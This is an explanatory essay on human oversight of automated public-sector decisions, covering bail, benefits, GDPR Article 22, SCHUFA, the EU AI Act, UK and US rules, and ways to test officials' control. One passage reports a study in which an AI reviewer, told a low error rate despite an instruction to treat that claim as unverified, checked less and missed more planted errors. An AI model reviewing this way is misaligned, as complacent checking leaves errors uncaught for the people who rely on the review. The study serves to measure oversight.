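Bail decisions are unusually easy to evaluate because the law in that city gave judges a single narrow aim, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing something else, such as preventing only violent crime, and found similar results. Few public decisions have such a clear aim. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest for eight months, and argue in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that public services often define their outcomes poorly and inconsistently.

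The Allegheny score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. The worker decides whether to open an investigation now, which also depends on what the caller said, whether someone investigated the family recently and how many investigators are free. A worker could close a high-scoring report for a good reason and still count as wrong if another call came in. Similarly, if the law excuses late reporting after a bereavement, a benefits official who follows it and continues a bereaved claimant's payment may lower the office's measured accuracy.

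An official could use this defence to justify almost any rejection by appealing to an aim that nobody measures. An office can guard against this by asking which aim the official had in mind and whether the law recognises it. It would accept "the claimant's husband died that week" as a reason, but probably not "she seemed honest".

### A limited number of rejections

A possible compromise is to let officials reject a fixed number of outputs and leave them to choose which. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how an official should spend such a budget. The official should reject an output only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the rejection for later:

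gain now ≥ V(t, k) − V(t, k − 1)

Here, t is the number of cases still to come, k is the number of rejections left, and V is the total benefit the official can expect from those cases.

Suppose an official has one rejection and two cases. Each output has a 50% chance of being right, and rejecting a right output gains the claimant nothing. Rejecting a wrong one gains the claimant either $100 or $1,900, with equal probability. Saving the rejection for the second case is worth $500 on average, so in the first case the official should correct a $1,900 error but let a $100 error stand. If the possible gains were $900 and $1,100, saving the rejection would still be worth $500, but the official should correct either error in the first case.

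Multiplying every amount by ten would not change these decisions, because the value of waiting also rises tenfold. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. The decisions depend instead on how the gains are distributed. An official should be patient if a few cases have very large gains and most have small ones, and should use rejections steadily if the gains are all similar.

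In the model, the official can see exactly how much a rejection would gain, an ability the bail judges mostly lacked. If an official rejected 100 outputs and was right about 40, the office would make 20 more errors than if it had followed the system. Limiting the official to ten of those rejections, chosen at random, would cut the extra errors to two, but banning rejections would eliminate them. If the official instead chose the ten clearest cases and was right about nine, the office would make eight fewer errors than if it had followed the system. A limit therefore helps if officials' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. It would have done little to separate the better bail judges from the weaker ones, because both groups rejected recommendations about equally often.

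Pokharel and colleagues also examined records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. No formal tool recommended a placement, so the researchers trained a simple model to predict the usual choice and counted departures from its predictions as discretion. When people moved out of transitional housing and freed places, caseworkers became less likely to choose a shelter for households the model predicted would go to transitional housing. The odds of any departure were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays.

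Responding to free places is sensible, but the difference on Mondays is harder to interpret. More difficult cases may have built up over the weekend, or a household's placement may have depended partly on the day it arrived, which would be noise. The data cannot establish that a formal budget would improve decisions, because the caseworkers had none and the records do not show whether the departures left households better off.

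A limit on rejections makes most sense when officials are giving out something in limited supply, such as housing places, and much less sense when they are correcting mistakes. If a faulty update underpaid 400 claimants, an official allowed ten rejections would have to leave most of them underpaid, however obvious the fault was.

### When a rejection helps

The evidence favours rejections that rest on a specific fact. The official should be able to verify the fact, the system should not already have taken it into account, and it should bear strongly on the decision. Officials also need time to look for such facts. If many officials keep citing the same fact, it probably belongs in the formula. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the information that the better judges used. When the system is accurate and the official has only an impression of the claimant, accepting the output is usually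 better.

An office that looks only at officials' average accuracy could miss the difference between rejections based on evidence and rejections based on hunches. Suppose officials reject 100 outputs. In 30 cases they have payslips proving that the output is wrong. In the other 70 they rely on a hunch and are right 15 times. They therefore make 55 errors, compared with 45 if they had followed the system every time. Banning all rejections would prevent those ten extra errors, but banning only those based on hunches would reduce the total to 15. The officials' poor average is no reason to uphold an output that a claimant's payslips prove wrong.

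## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

European and British data-protection law gives people extra safeguards against decisions that software makes alone, including the right to have a human review the case. Those safeguards do not apply if a person made the decision, so an official who signs every output can still change a claimant's legal position. A public body therefore has a reason to insist that its officials make the decisions, as the Home Office did about IPIC, whether or not those officials have effective control.

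When the law treats a decision as made by a person, the claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal but lose the right to learn how the system reached its result. In his article on human oversight, Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. Courts and regulators still have to distinguish the two, and some now look at what the person actually does.

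### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefits would clearly qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Public bodies will usually need that legal authorisation.

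A public body cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an official sign an algorithm's decision. Guidelines that Europe's data-protection regulators adopted in 2018 require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that they had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

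In those cases the question was whether a person had done enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, deals with a different way of avoiding Article 22, in which one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

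The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. It also concluded that the score affected people significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient.

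The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker, so it would have no duty to explain to OQ how it had calculated her score. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it would not know how the score was calculated.

### What SCHUFA means for a benefits office

If the hypothetical benefits system stops payments at midnight and an official reviews the case at nine that morning, Article 22 applies even without relying on the SCHUFA ruling, because no person took part before the output took effect. The official's later review may be one of the safeguards the law requires, but it does not make the stop a human decision.

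SCHUFA matters more if officials sign each proposal before the payment stops. If they have signed all 10,000, a claimant could argue that the proposal was the real decision, because it determined what the official did. The office could reply that SCHUFA involved two separate organisations, whereas it holds all the relevant information and can explain the output. This reply addresses the Court's concern that the person affected might not get an explanation, but not its concern that organisations could avoid Article 22 by describing the output as mere preparation. The claimant's argument seems stronger, though the Court has not ruled on a case like this.

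The claimant's argument would be even stronger if a rule barred the official from changing the output. The official would then have less freedom than a bank, which could in theory have lent to OQ despite her score.

If the claimant won this argument, the office would need a law authorising the automated decision and would have to provide the safeguards, but the payment would not necessarily be restored. According to the Court of Justice, that law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. It must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. As the organisation responsible for the data, the office must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, so signatures alone would be a poor defence.

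The ruling does not define "strongly". Commentary on Mondaq, a legal website, raises the question of what the word means in practice and which features of a decision could prove that it applies. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. Another court could therefore reach a different result about a similar score if lenders gave it less weight.

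The overall rate at which officials accept a system's outputs can be a misleading test of whether a person made the decisions. Suppose the system proposes to continue 9,000 payments and to stop 1,000. Officials accept every proposal to continue but reject 400 of the proposals to stop. They have accepted 96% of all outputs but only 60% of those that would harm a claimant. The finding in SCHUFA concerned insufficient scores, which suggests that courts should look at the acceptance rate for harmful outputs.

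Even a 99% acceptance rate for proposals to stop would not by itself prove strong reliance. A court that treated it as proof would classify a careful office with an accurate system the same as an office that never opened its files. A better test would be whether officials would have noticed and rejected a wrong proposal, but an office's ordinary records rarely show that.

### Later cases and the proposed amendment

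The Court of Justice returned to automated credit decisions in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to know. The ruling makes the right to an explanation more useful but does not define when a decision-maker draws strongly on a score.

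The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. By March, member states had resisted the change. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise in the Council of the EU appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22.

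National governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's account describes changes to the rules on research, sensitive data and data breaches, but does not mention automated decisions. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin only after its members agreed on their own position. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

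### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates a decision about a person, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system. Its requirements for human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

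- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system makes recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This list shares much with the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues. Understanding and interpretation give the overseer epistemic access, while the ability to override or stop the system gives them causal power. The agency using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

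The requirement about automation bias covers only whether officials can remain aware of the bias, not whether they can resist it. In the flight-simulator experiments, explaining the two kinds of error reduced only one of them. A developer's lawyers might accept an on-screen warning as sufficient even if it doesn't help an official who has seven minutes for each case.

The power to "reverse" an output also comes with no set time for using it, so a developer could build a working reverse function and the agency could still use it too late.

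For systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In one of the flight-simulator experiments, adding a second person made no measurable difference. Separate verification may work better, because two people watching the same screen can each assume the other is checking.

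A system described as advisory can still fall under the Act. A listed system is not high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow preparatory task, but this exception does not apply if it profiles people. A benefits system that scores claimants would therefore probably remain high-risk even if an official made every decision. However, a recital to the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a simple income match might not count as AI. It can still harm claimants just as much, as Robodebt did by averaging incomes.

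Agencies do not yet have to comply with these requirements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that EU lawmakers separated the amendments to the AI Act from the rest of the Digital Omnibus because deadlines in August 2026 were approaching. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The amendments became law that summer. The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefit decisions and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A claimant whose payment stops before December 2027 will have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

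### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate many significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the Information Commissioner's Office as describing this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

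The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that uses such data in a solely automated decision generally needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A disability benefits office would usually need legal authority.

The Act does not define meaningful human involvement, but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the person should consider the relevant data, be trained to understand the system, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should be involved in every case, because spot checks leave some people with a fully automated decision. They must also act before the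 organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it.

An official who reviews an output only after it has been committed is too late to pass this test. People who only enter data into the system or who designed it do not pass either. The Australian delegates who may correct an assessor's answers but not the resulting level of funding would therefore have difficulty passing. The benefits official with a working reject button might pass, if they have time to read the file and do read it.

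The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes meaningful human involvement before a decision from human intervention after it. Intervention is a safeguard for someone who has already received a solely automated decision. If a person was meaningfully involved in making the decision, it was not solely automated and the safeguards never applied. An office that overstates what its officials do can therefore deny a claimant the right to ask for a human review by saying that a human was already involved.

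A different part of the guidance may exempt some committed outputs from these rules. In the ICO's view, a system does not make a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An office could plausibly argue this about a formula that pays everyone over 70 the same supplement, but not about one that evaluates a claimant's history to estimate the risk of fraud. The ICO's example of an automated decision is one in which a system uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. Some formulas between these extremes are simple but badly wrong, and a claimant harmed by one may have no safeguard under these rules.

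Other parts of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* use different tests. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would fall outside that definition if an analyst could have rejected the output but never looked at it. The police and other law-enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

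The Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare certain kinds of human involvement meaningful or not. A future government could use this power to decide whether a quick signature counts as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator intends to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The ICO's assessment of the draft's likely effects (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The draft is good evidence of how the regulator would approach a complaint, but a court could interpret the Act differently.

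### American rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how US federal agencies should manage AI. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by assigning an official to oversee the decision.

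Agencies have to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and were to stop using any system that did not meet them, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system.

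This approach avoids much of the argument about whether an official's involvement was meaningful, but "a principal basis" is unclear in some of the same ways as "draws strongly". The memorandum is also an instruction to agencies, not a statute, so a claimant will usually need another law to enforce a right in court. It does not cover state governments' own systems, such as the one Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Spatola writes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing their own rules for government AI, with measures such as impact assessments and human review.

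### Discretion, hearings and computer-generated letters

Courts had to decide what counts as an official's own decision long before agencies used AI. *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (decided by the House of Lords in 1970, reported in 1971) concerned a British ministry that could give companies grants for new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grants for them.

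The company lost; the ministry had listened to its arguments before refusing the grants. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority handling many applications could develop a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule. But the authority must not "shut [its] ears to an application", and must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Lawyers call a breach of this principle fettering a discretion.

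An algorithm's output can work much like the £25 rule in *British Oxygen*. Under that case, the benefits office may routinely follow the system, and a year in which officials never reject its output does not by itself prove that anyone acted unlawfully. The office would have a problem if officials could not enter a different result in the software, because they could then listen to a claimant but not act on what they heard. The principle is less helpful to claimants who do not know what the system got wrong, since they cannot raise something new without knowing what the office has already considered.

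*Morgan v. United States* (1936) reached the US Supreme Court after the secretary of agriculture set maximum fees for livestock agents in Kansas City. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on his subordinates. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Under his ruling, the secretary could miss hearings and let subordinates collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but he had to consider it himself before deciding.

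By this standard, an official could use a summary written by software, just as the secretary could use one written by his staff. But an official who signed without considering any evidence would not have heard the case. Such a failure is hard to prove. By the time the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the secretary had testified that he dipped into the bulky record from time to time to get its drift. The Court overturned his order because the procedure had been unfair to the agents, and did not decide whether he had read enough.

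After a later order, the agents' lawyers questioned the secretary at length about how he had reached it. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled that he should never have been questioned this way. Courts do not examine how a judge thinks, and the Court held that they should show a senior official the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

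Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Officials could not do their jobs if every disappointed applicant could cross-examine them, and some might write misleading reasons to protect themselves. But the restraint can leave a claimant with a right to an official's judgement and no practical way to show that the official never exercised it. Software logs could provide evidence without a court needing to ask what the official was thinking, for example by recording that the official had a 50-page file open for four seconds.

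In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. A tax official had entered information into a template, and the system produced a letter telling Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, that he could pay a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest, by a certain date. He paid, believing that the tax office had agreed to waive the remaining interest. The tax office then told him that nobody had decided to waive it.

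Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and no official had reached the conclusion in the letter. The third judge, Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how governments acted. His view better reflects the position of someone who receives such a letter and cannot know what happened inside the office.

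*Pintarich* could help or hurt a claimant whose benefits stopped overnight. If the law requires a decision before the office may stop a payment, the lack of one could make the stop unlawful. But if the claimant asks a court to review the decision, the office might argue that there is no decision to review.

### When a statute makes the output binding

These doctrines protect an official's judgement only where the law calls for it. Under *British Oxygen*, an authority may not close its mind to a choice that Parliament has given it. If Parliament has instead required officials to apply a formula, as it has for the Australian delegates, they have no discretion to fetter. The *Morgan* cases also help little, because an official who hears a claimant's arguments about the formula still has no power to depart from it. The hearing matters only for checking the facts used in the formula.

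A legislature can also avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by declaring that a computer's decision counts as a person's. Australian social security law does this by treating a decision by an approved computer program as one made by the head of the department. That gives claimants a decision to appeal against, but it means that a decision no longer requires a mental process.

Some legal challenges remain possible. If a minister made the formula under a statute, a court can decide whether the statute gave the minister the power to make it. In countries whose constitutions limit the legislature, a court may examine the formula itself. In 2016, a federal judge in Idaho ruled that a tool the state used to set budgets for disabled adults violated their right to due process, partly because the data behind it were badly flawed. The plaintiffs did not need to show that an official had failed to think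 about their cases, because they were challenging the tool.

EU law also limits what a national legislature can do. If SCHUFA applies to a binding output, the national law authorising it must still let people challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. The Court of Justice has not said whether the person who intervenes must be able to change the result. But a right to challenge an output that nobody may alter would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and probably not a suitable safeguard.

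### The moral crumple zone

A law that treats an official as the decision-maker can also make that official the person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, much of the public criticism fell on the people operating the plant or flying the plane.

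The case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she had some control. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, including its failure to address how predictably people who monitor automated cars stop paying attention.

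The Post Office scandal fits Elish's idea better, because subpostmasters were held responsible for false shortfalls produced by Horizon, a system they had no control over. They used the system but did not oversee it, which suggests that the idea applies to anyone held responsible for an output they cannot correct.

In other public scandals, the main public blame seems to have fallen on senior officials and governments rather than on low-ranking staff. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached their code of conduct over Robodebt. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to people its unemployment agency had wrongly accused. After England's exam grading failed, the head of Ofqual resigned and the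 government removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but the minister who had set the policy stayed in office for another year.

A system may even protect the officials who use it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Albright explained the leniency of Kentucky's judges in much the same way.

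These well-known cases are unrepresentative because they became scandals only after someone showed that the same fault had harmed many people. By then it was hard to blame each harm on a different official. An official who signs a single wrong decision may be as isolated as the subpostmasters were, because the official's name is on the letter and they may have no way to show that the system has made the same mistake elsewhere.

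## Testing and restoring an official's control

Counting how often officials reject an algorithm's outputs is the easiest way to check on them, but two offices can have the same rejection rate even if officials have far more control in one than in the other. Green notes that some official guidance uses this measure and warns that decisions may count as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often.

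Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the officials in each office reject 50.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 | 3 |
| Right outputs rejected | 10 | 47 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 47 |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 80% | 6% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 20 | 94 |

If the officials had accepted every output, each office would have made 50 wrong decisions. Office A's officials cut that number to 20, while Office B's nearly doubled it. Office B would have caught two or three errors by picking 50 cases at random.

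### Deciding a sample of cases again

Comparing how well offices catch wrong outputs requires knowing which outputs were wrong. To find out, a second official can decide a sample of cases again from the original files, without seeing the output or the first official's decision. If about 5% of outputs are wrong, a simple random sample of 100 cases would contain only about five wrong outputs. Suppose an office accepted 950 outputs and rejected 50. It is more efficient to decide all 50 rejected cases again, along with one in five of the accepted ones, and multiply the errors found among the accepted cases by five to estimate their total.

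In Office A, the 190 accepted cases would contain about two of the ten missed errors, which gives the correct estimate of 80%. By chance they might contain none, which would give an estimate of 100%, or four, which would give 67%. In Office B, the accepted cases would usually contain between four and 15 missed errors, which gives an estimate between 4% and 13%. The sample is large enough to tell these two offices apart but too small to rank two fairly good ones.

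The second official can also be wrong. If they are wrong in 5% of cases, they will disagree with about 47 of the 940 right outputs that Office A accepted, and the office's estimated catch rate will fall from 80% to about 40%. An office should therefore send disagreements to a third person and measure how often its reviewers agree. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a paper on the oversight of medical AI, includes an agreement check in which ten clinicians rated the same 50 errors. The clinicians could also write their own correction before seeing a model's draft.

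Having a second official decide a case cannot reveal an error if the file lacks the necessary evidence. If a claimant's payslips never reached the office, both officials will probably make the same mistake. The method also fails if the second official must apply the same formula as the first, as in Australia's aged care system. Testing that formula requires someone who is free to judge how much help the older person needs.

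### Planting known errors

An office can instead create test cases for which it already knows the right answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with performance tests. A checklist might ask whether officials are adequately trained and know about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor can complete it quickly, but Office B might pass every item. In a performance test, officials oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions accurately.

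Performance tests are expensive and need people with research expertise. Results from one office may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people if its results are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss an office that clearly passes the checklist and still catches few errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece, argues for testing people for every high-risk use, which is the safer policy for decisions about someone's income.

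A supervisor in the benefits office could test officials by adding invented cases to their ordinary workload. If officials catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If they catch 16 of 20, the estimate is still 80%, but the range widens to 56–94%. The test must also include correct outputs, since otherwise officials could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Officials should face the usual forms and deadlines, because the test would exaggerate their control if it made overriding an output easier than it normally is. If they also say privately which outputs they thought were wrong, the office can distinguish errors they missed from errors they noticed but approved.

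The number of planted errors can affect how carefully people look. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking drafts with planted errors caught none without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. It also checked more when told, truthfully, that the error rate was higher. When the researchers told it the rate was 3% but instructed it to treat claims about the system's track record as unverified, it still made seven fewer lookups, and the share of errors it missed rose by 17.5 percentage points.

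Officials may react differently from an AI reviewer, but they too could check more carefully if they know that a test contains many errors. An office can reduce this problem by planting only one error in every 100 cases, although it would then need 10,000 cases to include 100 errors. Errors copied from past cases may also be unrealistically easy to spot, because a supervisor can copy only those that somebody found.

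### Measuring whether rejections arrive in time

Planted errors test whether officials notice and reject a wrong output, but not whether a real claimant gets the money in time. To measure the delay, the office has to record when the output took effect, when the official rejected it, when the money arrived, and when every connected system had the corrected record.

Suppose that 30 of Office A's 40 correct rejections take effect the next day, before the claimants miss any money, and the other ten take 60 days. Officials catch 80% of the errors and 75% of their corrections arrive in time, so effective control is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The average delay of about 16 days would be a poor summary, because each correction takes either one day or 60.

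Software logs may record when an official closed the case instead of when the claimant could pay the rent. They also omit cases where an official noticed an error but didn't reject the output because it was too late. The office could find some of these cases by asking claimants when their payments resumed and officials which errors they had let stand.

### When officials miss errors

If officials miss planted errors, one remedy is to have them record a provisional view before they see the output. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts people's automatic acceptance of an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such features have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing features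 failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among participants less inclined towards effortful thinking.

That failure matters for public bodies because their officials often have to predict what someone will do. It is also a reason to rely less on the welfare simulation with language models, in which reviewers corrected more errors if they assessed a case first. Earlier experiments had more favourable results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to others.

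Features that force people to think about a system's advice can also make them ignore good advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people using these features relied less on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people working without AI. Officials may also resist the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and warns that too much interruption can make performance worse.

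Explanations work better when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The benefits office might therefore help officials more by showing the two conflicting income figures beside the payslips than by adding a paragraph of reasons to each proposal.

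Warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical context. In one, they told participants what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, framed as either a risk of error or a level of accuracy. They report that warning people about the risk of error reduced the influence of the AI's bias. But in the European Commission's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not make recruiters and bankers more cautious. Differences in the wording or the task may explain the different results.

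None of these changes gives an official more time. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, an official who now handles 60 cases in a seven-hour day could handle only 21, and the office would need nearly three times as many people. It could save money by helping officials look in the right place first. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers allowed only one lookup checked the line containing the error about twice as often as they would have by choosing at random, but they still missed most of the errors.

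Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, argue that agencies delivering public benefits should give dedicated staff enough time to analyse and overturn AI decisions. They acknowledge that agencies often adopt these systems to save work, and that existing research does not establish which oversight methods suit benefit decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. The law may direct attention to the wrong organisation, since a developer can add an on-screen warning but the benefits office sets each official's caseload.

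### When officials notice errors but sign anyway

If officials privately identify wrong outputs but still accept them, the office should look for what discourages them from rejecting those outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that officials document their reasons for agreeing with an output as well as for disagreeing with it. Rejecting an output then takes no extra paperwork, although officials may still fear being blamed for it.

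Requiring written reasons for acceptances as well as rejections would take much more time, however. If each reason takes four minutes to write, Office A would spend about three hours on its 50 rejections and another 63 hours on its 950 acceptances. Officials would soon paste "I agree with the recommendation" into the form. It might be better to ask them what evidence would show that the output is wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a finding that people relied less on AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. The office could limit the requirement to outputs that harm a claimant. It could also shorten the form for rejections, which would save time but leave fewer details for improving the system.

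Officials who fear missing a target could refer doubtful cases to a reviewer whose job does not depend on how many cases they finish. That reviewer should decide the case separately, because a second person watching the same screen made no difference in the flight-simulator experiment. The reviewer should also work outside the official's chain of command, because a colleague within it may be just as reluctant to challenge the employer's guidelines. But if every referral waits three weeks in a new queue, the delay only moves from the official to the reviewer. Withholding uncertain recommendations from officials could also reduce their fear of blame.

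A funded reserve helps if officials approve the algorithm's outputs because corrections would exceed the budget. The finance department, not the official, should have to find the money, and the office should not cut a team's budget when its officials make corrections. If the reserve covers 440 corrections a year but officials have made 300 by the end of February, the system probably has a fault that affects many cases. The office should then investigate the system and find more money for the claimants already affected, because refusing further corrections would leave the fault in place.

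### When rejections come too late

Another way to prevent harm from late rejections is to delay the action itself. If the benefits system waited a week before stopping a payment, an official who rejected the output on the third day would prevent any loss. Making the official wait before clicking "accept" instead may encourage thought, but it does not protect a claimant whose payment has already stopped.

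Most of the cost comes from paying people who are not entitled to the money. If officials catch every wrong output during the delay,

cost for each person protected = payment during the delay × (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs)

If the weekly payment is $400 and one output in 20 is wrong, a week's delay costs $7,600 for each person protected, unless the office later recovers the money. Australian officials overturned 27% of Penalty Zone failures. If the same share of outputs is wrong, the cost falls to about $1,080. A delay is therefore easier to justify when the system is less accurate. The delay achieves little if nobody reviews the case until the claimant complains, so the office should contact the claimant and assign an official on the first day.

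### Green's case for institutional oversight

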